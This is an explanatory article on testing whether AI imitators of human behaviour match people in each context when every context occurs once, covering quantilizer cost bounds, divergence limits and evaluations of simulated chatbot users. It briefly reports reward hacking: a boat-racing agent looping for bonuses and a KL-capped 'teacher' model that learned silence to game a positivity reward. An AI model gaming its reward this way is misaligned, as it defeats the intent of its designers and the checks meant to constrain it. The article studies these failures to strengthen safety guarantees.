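# Testing whether an AI imitator matches human choices in each context when every context is seen only once

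## Why an imitator must be right in each context, and why that is hard to check

An imitator is a machine-learning model trained to act as people would in the same situation. Developers use imitators in place of people, for example as simulated customers who test a chatbot before real customers use it, or as simulated drivers around a self-driving car in a computer model of traffic. Some proposals for making AI systems safe also rely on imitators, because an AI that stays close to ordinary human behavior should avoid most of the disasters that people avoid. Checking how closely an imitator matches people is partly a statistical problem. It is hard because we see only samples of human behavior, and in a long conversation or a drive through traffic, two people almost never face the same situation.

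For example, in *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8b to write the human side of chatbot conversations. They started from 384,336 English conversations in WildChat, a public log of people talking to ChatGPT. At each point where the user had to act, the model learned to predict what the user did, given a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. A three-turn conversation yields four such training examples, the last being the user's decision to stop.

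The context, written x, is everything the person had seen when choosing, such as the dialogue so far or the position on a chess board. The human distribution p(a|x) is the probability that a person takes action a in context x, and m(a|x) is the imitator's probability of the same action. Conditional fidelity means that m(a|x) agrees with p(a|x) in each context. Agreement on average is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the imitator take each action as often as people do across all contexts combined.

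Suppose people take some action 1% of the time overall. In the uniform case, they take it with probability 1% in every context. In the concentrated case, they always take it in 1% of contexts and never in the rest. An imitator that gives the action a 1% probability in every context has the correct overall rate in both cases, but it is right in every context of the uniform case and wrong in every context of the concentrated case. A forecaster is calibrated if, whenever it predicts a given probability, the event happens at that rate. The imitator is calibrated in both cases because it always predicts 1% and people take the action 1% of the time.

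Common scores for imitators are averages too. Naous and colleagues report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word) over all the test conversations. On PRISM, a set of conversations from outside the training data, UserLM-8b scores 7.42, compared with 40.86 for the general language model it started from. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show which contexts the remaining errors are in. In *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally state the stricter requirement that the contexts in which the two distributions differ must have total probability zero. They also prove that when many numbers describe the context, a standard test on contexts and responses together can end up comparing only overall frequencies.

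### The quantilizer and its cost bound

For many purposes, an imitator only needs to be right on average. A company that wants to know how many customers will give up on its chatbot can tolerate errors that cancel out across conversations, but those errors are unacceptable in a quantilizer, a design for AI agents that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. She proposed it because an agent that searches for the action with the highest score on a utility function tends to find actions that score well only because the function left something out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) cites the example of a boat-racing program that drove in a small circle to hit the same bonus repeatedly and never finished the race.

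A quantilizer limits the search for high-utility actions by starting from a base distribution of actions presumed safe, here the imitator's m(a|x). It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the top fraction θ of the probability, and draws at random from what is left. With θ = 1, it just imitates. As θ shrinks toward zero, it approaches an agent that picks the highest-utility action the imitator could take.

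The cost bound follows in two steps. Write Q(a|x) for the quantilizer's probability of action a. Keeping a fraction θ of the probability and rescaling it to sum to one multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most 1/θ, so for every action

Q(a|x) ≤ m(a|x) / θ.

Now let c(a,x) ≥ 0 be whatever harm the utility function overlooked. Multiplying both sides by c(a,x) and adding up over the actions gives

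expected cost under Q ≤ (1/θ) × expected cost under m.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the cost of its base distribution, and one that keeps the top 1% has at most 100 times, according to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work. This bound is useful because nobody has to know c to apply it. Costs must be non-negative because otherwise large hidden benefits could offset large harms in the base distribution, and the quantilizer might discard the actions that have those benefits.

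This bound compares the quantilizer with the imitator, but the designers trust people. Carey notes that in practice quantilizers have only samples from the base distribution, and counts this among the errors that may compromise the guarantee. To extend the bound to people, suppose some number K satisfies m(a|x) ≤ K p(a|x) for every action. Then Q(a|x) ≤ K p(a|x)/θ, and the expected cost is at most K/θ times that of a real person acting in the same context. With θ = 0.1 and K = 5, the factor is 50. The logarithm of the smallest such K is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, a measure of distance between distributions. The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes the quantilizer as the agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on this divergence from the base distribution.

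K depends on the action whose probability the imitator overestimates most. If people never take some action in context x and the imitator gives it any probability, no finite K exists and the guarantee fails. That action could be arbitrarily harmful even though the harm from people's own choices in that context would still be zero.

In the running example, suppose a quantilizer uses the 1%-everywhere imitator as its base distribution, θ is 0.01, and the action ranks first by utility. The quantilizer then takes the action every time. In the uniform case, this is a hundred times the human rate, the most the bound allows. In the concentrated case, the quantilizer also takes the action in the 99% of contexts where people never do.

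Average agreement would protect against a harm that was the same in every context, because the total harm would depend only on how often the action happens overall. But serious harms usually vary with context. Typing "yes, delete it" is harmless when the question is about a scratch file and ruinous when it is about the only copy of a thesis, so people answer the two questions differently.

Ordinary training does little to keep K small. It penalizes an imitator for giving low probability to things people did, but only weakly for giving a little probability to things they never do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects a more common safeguard, which limits an agent's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an imitator. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the agent's probabilities to the imitator's. To put numbers on the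 paper's two-outcome example, suppose people never take an action and the imitator gives it 1% probability. The imitator's training loss is then about 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm) above the best possible, which is hardly noticeable. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from people.

Cohen and colleagues expect such leftover probability wherever a situation is new, since a careful imitator cannot rule out an action merely because it has never seen it. An optimizer can then seek that action out. In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, while its divergence from the base model was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat cap, it learned to say nothing, because the student then fell silent and silence counted as neutral.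 With the 10-nat cap, it moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would show a teacher repeatedly answering with silence, which is a guess about a rare human action in a particular kind of context.

One proposed remedy is an imitator that uses many hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. With high probability, such an imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does, which means K = 1, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator's probabilities.

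### Testing a single context

A test must specify whether "human" means a population or one particular person. For a population, such as all users of a chatbot, p(a|x) is the probability that a randomly chosen member takes action a after seeing x. If half of a population would always accept an offer and the other half would always refuse it, the population's probability of accepting is 50%, but each person's is either 0% or 100%. An imitator that accepts with probability 50% therefore matches the population but none of its members.

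Imitating one person rather than a population also leaves a quantilizer with few alternatives, because when that person's choice is nearly certain, the top tenth of the distribution is mostly that same choice. It is harder to test as well, because three hundred people can answer the same question independently, but one person asked three hundred times will remember their earlier answers. Here p(a|x) refers to a population unless the text names an individual.

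Checking the imitator in one context is routine if there are enough responses to that context. An ordinary two-sample test compares a set of human responses with a set of the imitator's and calculates how often chance alone would make them differ at least this much if both came from the same distribution. Testers can estimate how often the imitator makes each choice as precisely as they like, so the number of human responses limits how precise the comparison can be.

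Suppose the imitator assigns a 1% probability to an action in context x, but people never take that action there. If the human rate really were 1%, the chance that n independent people would all avoid the action would be 0.99^n. This first falls below the conventional 5% threshold at n = 299, where it is 4.95%. So a test at that threshold can't reject the 1% claim until 299 people have faced the same context and all avoided the action.

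The same calculation is standard in medicine. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use it to work out how common a side effect could still be when no patient in a small trial has had it. Their formula is (1 − π)^n = α, where π is the rate to rule out, n is the number of patients and α is the error level. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a shortcut, called the rule of 3, to people who monitor drug safety. The rule puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n, so supporting a claimed rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses to the same context, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

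Even then, if all 299 people avoid the action, their responses put no upper limit on K. Their true rate is probably below 1%, but it might be 0.5%, which makes K equal to 2 for that action, or zero, which makes K infinite. Limiting K requires seeing at least one person take the action. A single occurrence among 299 responses puts the human rate above roughly 0.017% at the same confidence level, which caps K for that action at about 58. Refuting an imitator in one context takes many responses, and certifying it there for rare actions takes even more.

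### Why dialogue supplies one response per context

Ordinary dialogue data fall far short of 299. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) describes benchmarks with only one human reply per context, although many other replies would have been reasonable. Contexts rarely repeat because each turn adds to the history, which makes the context for the next choice longer and more specific. If each turn had only 100 equally likely options, there would be 100 million possible histories after four turns. *WildChat* (2024) contains 1,009,245 conversations, with an average of 2.52 exchanges each.

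Real turns can go far more than 100 ways. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) searched an older collection of 334 billion tokens for sequences from new human writing, taken from Reddit and scientific papers. They found that 98% of the ten-token sequences in the new text did not appear in the collection. The longest sequence ending at a given point in the new text that also appeared in the collection averaged 4.74 tokens, while a dialogue context often has hundreds. Contexts outside language also fail to repeat. A driver's context includes the positions and speeds of all the nearby vehicles over the past few seconds, and no two recordings match on all of them.

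Some contexts do repeat, mostly near the start of conversations. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a larger WildChat release contains so many recurring queries that a filter for repeated seven-word sequences cut 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. But conversations that open the same way soon diverge, because the chatbot words its reply differently each time and the users then want different things.

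Researchers can also create repeats by shortening the context. *Generating Relevant and Coherent Dialogue Responses using Self-separated Conditional Variational AutoEncoders* (2021) kept only the single utterance before each reply. After this, 408 contexts had several responses in DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and 90,149 did in OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles. The most repeated context had 29 responses in DailyDialog and 623 in OpenSubtitles, so no DailyDialog context reaches 299 even after shortening. Responses to the same shortened context also come from different original contexts. The replies to "Yes.", for example, come from people who had been discussing different things, so their frequencies describe an average over all those conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues,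 2026) makes a related compromise in studying a population of chatbot users. It uses a similar conversation with another user in place of a repeat, as part of a comparison that pools responses from different contexts.

Only the human responses are scarce. With some computing time, an imitator can produce ten thousand responses to the same context, or report m(a|x) directly, but the person in that context responded only once. Jin and colleagues use the imitator's availability in their leading example, which pairs the one observed response in each context with a fresh draw from the candidate model in the same context. Unlimited sampling shows what the imitator would do in x, but the data still contain only one human response there. For some questions about p(a|x), one response per context is provably too few, however many contexts the data contain.

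## Coins flipped once: what one response per context cannot show

Each context x is like a coin that lands heads with probability p(a|x) for some particular action a. Ordinary data contain one flip of each coin, and the tester has to judge the imitator's probabilities, m(a|x), from those flips.

Suppose an imitator gives the action a 1% probability in each of 100,000 contexts, all from different conversations so that the flips are independent. In the uniform case, the imitator is right about every coin, and the action occurs about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 31. In the concentrated case, about 1,000 of the contexts belong to the 1% in which people always take the action. People never take it in the rest, so the total is again about 1,000.

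Now suppose the special contexts follow no pattern, as if each context had independently been given a 1% chance of being special. In the concentrated case, any particular record of 100,000 flips with h heads then has probability 0.01^h × 0.99^(100,000 − h), because heads come up only in special contexts and tails only in ordinary ones. The record has the same probability in the uniform case, because each flip has a 1% chance of heads. Every possible dataset is therefore equally likely in both cases.

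A test's verdict depends only on the dataset, so any test rejects the imitator equally often in both cases. If the tester accepts a 5% rate of false alarms in the uniform case, the test will reject the faulty imitator in the concentrated case only 5% of the time. This remains true with ten million contexts instead of 100,000.

Other mixtures of coins with the same average are just as hard to tell apart. For example, half the coins could land heads 2% of the time and the other half never. A single flip of a randomly chosen coin lands heads with a probability equal to the mixture's average, so telling these mixtures apart requires flipping some coins more than once.

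In the uniform case, however, the imitator's m equals p in every context, while in the concentrated case it is off by 0.01 in 99% of contexts and by 0.99 in the rest, an average gap of 0.0198. Its average prediction loss is about 0.056 nats per context in both cases. No predictor can improve on that in the uniform case, but in the concentrated case a predictor that could identify the special contexts would have zero loss.

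### Refuting an imitator and certifying it

People usually have reasons for what they do, so in practice the special contexts would probably have something in common. Suppose they all fall within the 2% of contexts in which the chatbot has just offered to delete a file. A tester who looks only at those 2,000 contexts will see the action about 1,000 times, while the imitator predicts 20. This difference shows that the imitator is wrong, even though nobody responded twice to the same context and the tester still can't say which of the 2,000 contexts are special.

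To find this, the tester had to look at offers to delete files. If the tester had instead sorted the contexts by conversation length, and the special ones were equally common at every length, each group would have shown a rate of about 1% and the imitator would have passed. The tester can search more broadly by training a second model on part of the data and checking whether it predicts the remaining responses better than the imitator does. If it does so by more than chance allows, m cannot equal p. But training the imitator was already a search for such patterns, so its remaining errors are ones that this search missed, and a tester with similar models and data may well miss them too.

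To certify the imitator, a tester would have to show that m is close to p in nearly every context. That means ruling out every pattern of mismatch, including those nobody has thought of, as well as mismatches that follow no pattern. One response per context can refute conditional fidelity, but certifying it requires some assumption about how p varies from context to context.

### More than two possible actions

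The coin argument extends to any number of actions. Suppose an imitator picks evenly among k replies in every context, while people all give the same reply within a context, but that reply varies at random between contexts. Each human distribution is about as far from the imitator's as it could be, yet one human response per context looks exactly like draws from the uniform distribution. *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (Aliakbarpour and Silwal, 2019) uses this example to explain why a tester with one sample per source needs an assumption about how the sources resemble each other. The concentrated case is a lopsided version of this example with two options.

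They assume that all the sources err in the same direction. For each reply, the human probability is either at least as high as the reference probability in every context or at most as high in every context. The tester doesn't need to know which replies are too common and which are too rare. In their example, a player tries several prize wheels in a casino and suspects that they are unfair. The house would make the expensive prizes less likely and the cheap ones more likely on every wheel, though perhaps by different amounts.

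Under this assumption, the tester can count how many pairs of responses match. If every source is uniform, two responses match with probability 1/k. Otherwise, the probability for contexts i and j is

1/k + Σ e_i(a) e_j(a),

where the sum runs over the k replies and e_i(a) is the size of context i's deviation from 1/k on reply a. Since both contexts deviate in the same direction on every reply, no term of the sum is negative, and matches can only become more common. If the deviations could go either way, positive and negative terms could cancel.

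Let ε be the smallest total deviation that the test should detect, where total deviation is the sum of the absolute differences over all k replies. Aliakbarpour and Silwal prove that when the deviation is at least ε, the average matching probability is at least (1 + ε²/8)/k. Their test rejects when the share of matching pairs reaches (1 + ε²/16)/k. It needs on the order of √k/ε² responses, which is as few as a tester would need if all the responses came from a single distribution.

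The assumption rules out the concentrated case, in which people take the action more often than the imitator in 1% of contexts and less often in the rest. With only two options, it also implies that an imitator with the right overall rate is right in every context, because errors that all have the same sign can't cancel. The assumption may suit a crude imitator, such as one that is too polite in every conversation, but it suits a well-trained one poorly because training corrects the overall rates and leaves mostly errors that cancel.

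Aliakbarpour and Silwal also consider a weaker assumption, that every source departs substantially from uniform on the same set of options. They construct sources that all avoid a large set of options but whose responses coincide exactly as often as those from uniform sources, whether in pairs, triples or larger groups. A tester who doesn't know beforehand which options to watch can't tell these sources from uniform ones.

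When there are many possible replies, differences between contexts make even the average reply distribution harder to test. In *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples*, Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) compare two cases, each with k possible replies and k/2 contexts. In the first, each context always produces the same reply, and no two contexts share a reply. In the second, each context has two equally likely replies, and again no two contexts share any. With one reply per context, the tester sees k/2 different replies in both cases. Yet the average distribution is uniform over only half of the possible replies in the first case and over all k in the second.

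With k/2 contexts or fewer, therefore, no test can reliably tell whether the average is uniform. With on the order of k/ε² contexts, the tester can estimate the whole average distribution directly. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this takes multiples of 50,000 responses, whereas a test on a single distribution would need multiples of about 224, the square root of 50,000. Garg and colleagues leave open which assumptions, in general, would make one sample per source enough for the test that needs fewer samples.

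### Intervals for the probability in one context

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, a tester might ask for a range of plausible values for p(a|x). A procedure would use the data to compute an interval for each new context, and the interval would have to contain p(a|x) 95% of the time on average over contexts, whatever the human distribution is. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that when contexts never repeat, any such interval must also contain the outcome 95% of the time, where the outcome is 1 if the person takes the action and 0 otherwise.

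For example, suppose people take an action with probability 0.5 in every context. Even with a lot of data, the interval usually can't be narrow, because it has to contain the next outcome 95% of the time, and that outcome is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The interval must therefore include both 0 and 1, and so everything between them, at least 90% of the time. A second theorem gives the shortest average length that any valid procedure could achieve, which is 0.95 in this example. The formula does not include the sample size, so this limit is the same for a thousand responses as for a billion.

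If people take the action with probability 1% in every context, the interval's shortest possible average length is 0.10, ten times the rate. The interval must also include 0 about 95% of the time. For a quantilizer, including 0 matters more than the length, because K then has no limit.

Barber proves the first theorem by replacing the real world with a long list. We draw M contexts at random, flip each one's coin once, and fix the result as the response to that context, so every p(a|x) is now 0 or 1. We then draw the n contexts in the dataset from the list. Unless some context comes up twice, nothing distinguishes these data from data drawn in the real world, and the chance of a repeat is at most n²/M. With n = 100,000 and a list of a trillion contexts, that is 1%, and a longer list makes it as small as we like.

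In the world of the list, the interval has to contain a probability that equals the recorded outcome. A procedure that works for every human distribution must work there, so its interval contains the outcome 95% of the time. The procedure receives the same kind of data in the real world, so its interval must contain the outcome 95% of the time there too. Applying this construction to the uniform case produces the concentrated case.

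Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, illustrate the problem by plotting the same data twice. One plot has a smooth curve through the middle of the noisy points, and the other has a jagged curve that passes close to nearly every point. A finite sample can't establish that the true curve is the smooth one, so an interval that is valid without assumptions has to allow for the jagged one. A similar impossibility theorem applies to comparing two unknown conditional distributions.

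### How many repeats chance provides

These theorems assume that no context ever occurs twice, but real contexts sometimes repeat. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, work out how much repetition a tester needs. They measure the variety of contexts by an effective number, the smallest number of contexts that together account for nearly all of the probability. Assumption-free intervals can become short only if this number is well below the square of the sample size.

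Among n responses there are about n²/2 pairs. If there are M equally likely contexts, each pair has a 1/M chance of sharing one, so the expected number of pairs that share a context is about n²/(2M). When M is much larger than n², the data will probably contain no repeated contexts, leaving the tester with only one response for each context observed.

The table shows this calculation for n = 100,000. Lee and Barber find that the length of the best possible intervals grows with M at the rate given in the last column. The actual length also depends on a constant, so the column is useful only for comparing rows.

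| Equally likely contexts (M) | Expected coinciding pairs | Chance that the next context is new | M^(1/4) / n^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 0.005% | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 50 | 99.9% | 0.32 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 99.999% | 1.00 |

The second row is surprising because the tester can say something about the human probability in the next context even though, nine times out of ten, nobody in the data has faced that context. Lee and Barber's procedure starts from a guess at that probability, which could be the imitator's m. It then uses the contexts that happened to occur at least twice to estimate how far off the guess tends to be. In the running example, about 99 of the 5,000 coinciding pairs would disagree in the uniform case, with one person taking the action and the other not, while none would disagree in the concentrated case. Because the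 contexts repeated by chance, what the tester learns from them also applies to contexts that occurred once or never.

Dialogue reaches the lower rows of this table within a few turns. With 100 equally likely options per turn, there are 10 billion possible histories after five turns, which is about the point where a sample of 100,000 responses stops containing repeated histories. Collecting ten times as many responses would raise n² from 10 billion to a trillion, which is enough for one more turn.

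The contexts that repeat in real chat logs are mostly common openings. These repeats can support conclusions about those openings, but they are not a random sample of the contexts that arise deep in a conversation. If most of the probability lies in long, distinctive histories, the effective number of contexts remains enormous even when many conversations start the same way.

Lee and Barber show that the threshold stays the same even if the tester knows exactly how often each context occurs, because the uncertainty is about what people do in a context. A company that logged billions of conversation histories without the users' next replies would face the same threshold. Restricting the question to whether people take one particular action doesn't change the threshold either.

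### The average gap for a perfect imitator

A tester who can't check individual contexts might still hope to use the data to compute an upper bound on the average gap between m and p that holds with 95% confidence and without any assumptions.

Suppose the imitator is perfect, with m = p = 1% in every context, so the true gap is zero. In the concentrated case the gap is 0.0198, and a valid procedure must report at least that much in 95% of datasets. Since each possible dataset has the same probability in both cases, the procedure must also report at least 0.0198 in 95% of datasets when the imitator is perfect.

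This is the worst possible value. If people take the action 1% of the time overall and the imitator always predicts 1%, the average gap can't exceed 0.0198, however the human probabilities vary across contexts. The tester could have calculated that limit from the overall rate alone, so keeping track of which response came from which of the 100,000 contexts has added nothing to the guarantee.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general version for contexts that never repeat. For any estimate of the human probabilities, an assumption-free upper bound on its average gap is, with the stated confidence, at least the average variance of the outcomes. An action with probability p has variance p(1 − p), or 0.0099 at 1% and 0.25 at 50%. This limit holds for any sample size. Because it has to cover every estimate, it is lower than the 0.0198 that applies to this imitator.

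The tester can always compute an upper bound on the average gap between m and p by taking the average distance between the imitator's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and adding a margin for sampling error. This works because, on average, the distance is never smaller than the gap. If people were almost perfectly predictable and the imitator predicted them correctly, the distance would be close to zero, and one response per context would be enough to show that the average gap is small. Where people's choices vary, the bound includes all of that variation, because the tester can't distinguish randomness in what people do from differences between contexts that the imitator has missed.

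For rare actions, even a small average gap can be too large. An assumption-free bound that cannot go below about one percentage point does not protect a quantilizer with θ = 0.01, because an error of that size can make it always choose an action that people never take.

The tester can certify the average over a group of contexts without assumptions. Suppose the tester divides the 100,000 contexts into ten equal groups, using a rule fixed before looking at the responses. If people take the action 1% of the time in one group, its 10,000 responses determine that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and more data would narrow the range. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version without sharp group boundaries, which estimates a weighted average around each context and gives similar contexts more weight.

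To infer the probability in one context from its group's average, the tester has to assume that p barely changes within the group. Barber defines the blur of a grouping as the average distance between each context's probability and its group's average. If the blur is zero, each context's probability equals its group's average. But the blur is itself an average gap, and one response per context can't show that it is small. With all 100,000 contexts in a single group, the blur is zero in the uniform case and 0.0198 in the concentrated case.

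## Simulated chatbot users: comparing pooled behavior

One response per context is enough to certify averages over groups, and evaluations of simulated chatbot users mostly compare averages over very large groups. Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, using 5,000 real WildChat conversations for each. For each real conversation, they gave every simulator a summary of what the user wanted and had it hold its own conversation with an assistant, to compare with the real one. Twenty-two of the simulators were general language models instructed to act like a user. The other two, UserLM-8b and humanlm-opinion, were trained for the role.

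Conversations almost never repeat word for word, so the researchers compared descriptions of users' behavior. A language model described each user on six facets: their requests, their responses to the assistant, the background they supplied, their style, and the function of each message under two standard labeling schemes, with labels such as "inform" or "thank". The researchers told the model to leave out the topic. An embedding model then turned each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the pooled descriptions of real and simulated users into 500 clusters.

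This gives the percentage of real conversations and the percentage of simulated conversations that fall in each cluster. Mehri and colleagues compared the two sets of percentages using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each set from an even mixture of the two and is zero when the sets are identical. Two groups of real users would also differ somewhat, so as a baseline they paired each real conversation with one in which a different user had a similar goal. The table shows some of the divergences from real users.

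| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | .028 | .020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .466 |
| humanlm-opinion | .247 | .531 |
| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .479 |
| UserLM-8b | .349 | .411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .608 | .660 |

On coding tasks, even the best simulator is almost nine times as far from real users as the matched users are. UserLM-8b did best on writing tasks, but its training data overlap with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated coding users included too few who were terse and businesslike and too many who said hello and gave enthusiastic thanks.

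To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 graduate students 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This supports the clustering, although the students couldn't check the descriptions against the conversations. The ranking of simulators barely changed when the number of clusters varied from 50 to 2,000. But when the researchers embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, which they attribute to shared words and topics.

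### How a pooled match can hide errors

The matched conversations are the closest these data come to a second person facing the same context, but the comparison uses them only as a group. Pairing each conversation with a random one from the matched set would leave the divergence of .028 unchanged. The divergence shows that two groups of people with similar goals behave alike overall, but it could be just as small if the two people in every pair behaved differently.

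The same is true of the simulators' scores. Suppose half of the coding conversations are about fixing a broken script, half are about learning to program, and users are either terse or chatty.

| Share of users who are terse | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a script | 90% | 10% |
| Learning to program | 10% | 90% |
| All conversations | 50% | 50% |

This simulator gets both kinds of conversation badly wrong, but its pooled divergence is zero if each style has its own cluster. This happens because the descriptions leave out the topic and the clusters can't show which users were terse. A simulator that was terse half the time in both kinds of conversation would also score zero.

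Pooled divergence can therefore fall just because the simulated users are more varied. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation, the divergence fell to .226, below that of either model alone. The mixture may also be closer to people in each context, but a better overall assortment of users would lower the divergence even if it were not.

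*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a second evaluation from that year, found a good pooled match despite underlying errors. It compared seven simulation methods with about 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains, including job applications, mental health and songwriting. Its framework, realsim, measures eight aspects of behavior, such as intent, feedback and emotion. UserLM came second on the pooled distribution of emotions, at a distance of 3.0 from real users. The best method scored 2.1 and the worst 18.8.

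Liu and colleagues then calculated how often each emotion appeared in each domain and correlated the real and simulated frequencies across domains. UserLM came last, with an average correlation of 0.47, and the method that had narrowly beaten it on pooled emotion came first, with 0.73. Real users expressed more sadness when writing songs and poems than when brainstorming brand names, and UserLM did not reproduce this difference. The frequencies of rare emotions are noisy because each domain has only 50 to 95 conversations, but the same noise affected all the simulators.

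Dividing conversations by domain helps only if the errors differ between domains. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones. In *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot's help. The simulators that were trained on these conversations or given examples of them roughly matched people on summary statistics such as conversation length. But a classifier could tell the real and simulated conversations apart with 99% accuracy, and a much simpler one that used only words and pairs of words reached 92%.

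A classifier can also miss differences it wasn't trained to find. One trained only on conversations from a prompted simulator recognized 4% of a fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated, while one trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations recognized all of them. If a developer adjusts a simulator until an old classifier can no longer detect it, the changes might only have replaced the errors that classifier detects with errors it misses.

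How easily a difference between simulated and real users can be detected doesn't show how much it matters. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) used 483 customer-service episodes in which people had dealt with an AI agent. They measured how human-like each simulator's dialogue was and how well it reproduced the agent's successes and failures with real people. The two measures ranked the simulators differently, so a tester has to decide which features of behavior to compare.

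### Test functions

A test function f(x,a) assigns a number to each combination of context x and action a. For example, it might be 1 if the chatbot has just offered to delete a file and the user accepts, and 0 otherwise. If people accept more often than the imitator would in the same contexts, the average of f will be higher for people's actions than for the imitator's.

To measure this, take one context from each of n separate conversations, together with the action the person took there. The gap for f is

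G(f) = (1/n) Σ_i [ f(x_i,a_i) − Σ_a m(a|x_i) f(x_i,a) ].

The first term uses what the person did in context i, and the second is the average value of f when the imitator chooses the action. When there are too many possible replies to sum over, the tester can estimate the second term by sampling the imitator many times. If m equals p in every context, G(f) differs from zero only by chance. Otherwise, it estimates the average over contexts of Σ_a [p(a|x) − m(a|x)] f(x,a).

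This test pools responses from different contexts but keeps each response with its own context. It also gives the imitator the real conversation up to each response, so the imitator faces exactly the contexts that people faced. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users to a different assistant, so some of the measured gap could come from the difference between the assistants.

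To get a p-value, the tester keeps the contexts and redraws the actions. At every x_i, the imitator supplies a new action in place of the human one, and the tester computes the gap again for this artificial dataset. The tester then repeats this 999 times. If the imitator is right in every context, the human dataset is just one more draw of the same kind, so its gap is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 1,000. The p-value is

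(1 + number of redraws with a gap at least as large) / 1,000,

where size ignores the sign. If the human gap is larger than all 999 others, the p-value is 0.001. This calculation is valid for any sample size and any f, including one that is almost always zero, as long as the tester chose f without looking at the responses. The contexts come from separate conversations because each action in a conversation becomes part of the next context. Redrawing the action while keeping the next context would make the history inconsistent. Chess games raise the same difficulty.

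Suppose some feature splits 100,000 contexts in half. People take an action 2% of the time in the first half and never in the second, while the imitator gives it a 1% probability everywhere. If f counts every occurrence of the action, people take it about 1,000 times and the imitator predicts 1,000, so the test detects no difference. If f counts the action only in the first half, people still take it about 1,000 times, but the imitator predicts 500. The standard deviation of the imitator's count is √(50,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 22.2, so the human count is over 22 standard deviations above the imitator's prediction.

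This is the earlier mixture of 2% and 0% coins, which nobody could detect when the two kinds looked alike. Here the feature separates them, so one flip of each coin is enough to detect the mixture.

The feature can also be fairly rare. If people take an action 2% of the time and the imitator predicts 1%, a group of 900 contexts should contain 18 occurrences, about three standard deviations more than the predicted 9. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, the group needs about 9,000 contexts. Both groups are larger than the 299 responses needed to test a 1% claim against zero in a single context, but here each response can come from a different context.

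### The cost function as a test function

Test functions are directly relevant to a quantilizer because the cost c(a,x) is itself a function of the context and the action. Averaging the quantilizer's cost bound over contexts gives

average cost under Q ≤ (1/θ) × average cost under m.

Now take f = c. Over the whole population of contexts, G(c) is the average cost of people's actions minus the average cost of the imitator's, so the imitator's average cost equals the human average minus G(c). Therefore

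average cost under Q ≤ (1/θ) × (average human cost − G(c)).

If the imitator matched people perfectly, the bound would be the average cost of people's actions divided by θ. The gap for the cost function, G(c), is the correction for the imitator's errors. For example, if people's actions cost $2 on average, the imitator's actions cost $2.50, and θ is 0.1, then G(c) is −$0.50 and the bound rises from $20 to $25.

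The same formula applies in the concentrated case. Suppose the action has a cost of 1 in contexts where people never take it and 0 in the others. The average cost is 0 for humans and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for the 1%-everywhere imitator. With θ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99. The quantilizer from the running example always takes the action, so its average cost is exactly 0.99.

A tester who knew this cost function could detect the problem with one response per context, even if the special contexts looked like all the others, because the cost function distinguishes them. Over 100,000 contexts, the imitator would incur the cost 990 times on average and people never would, a difference of more than 31 standard deviations.

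Averages are hard to estimate when harm is rare and severe. Suppose people cause a loss of a million dollars in one context out of a million. Their average cost is $1 per context, but a sample of 100,000 contexts has about a 90% chance of containing no such loss, in which case their estimated average cost would be zero. So a known cost is easy to check only if its largest values are not too rare.

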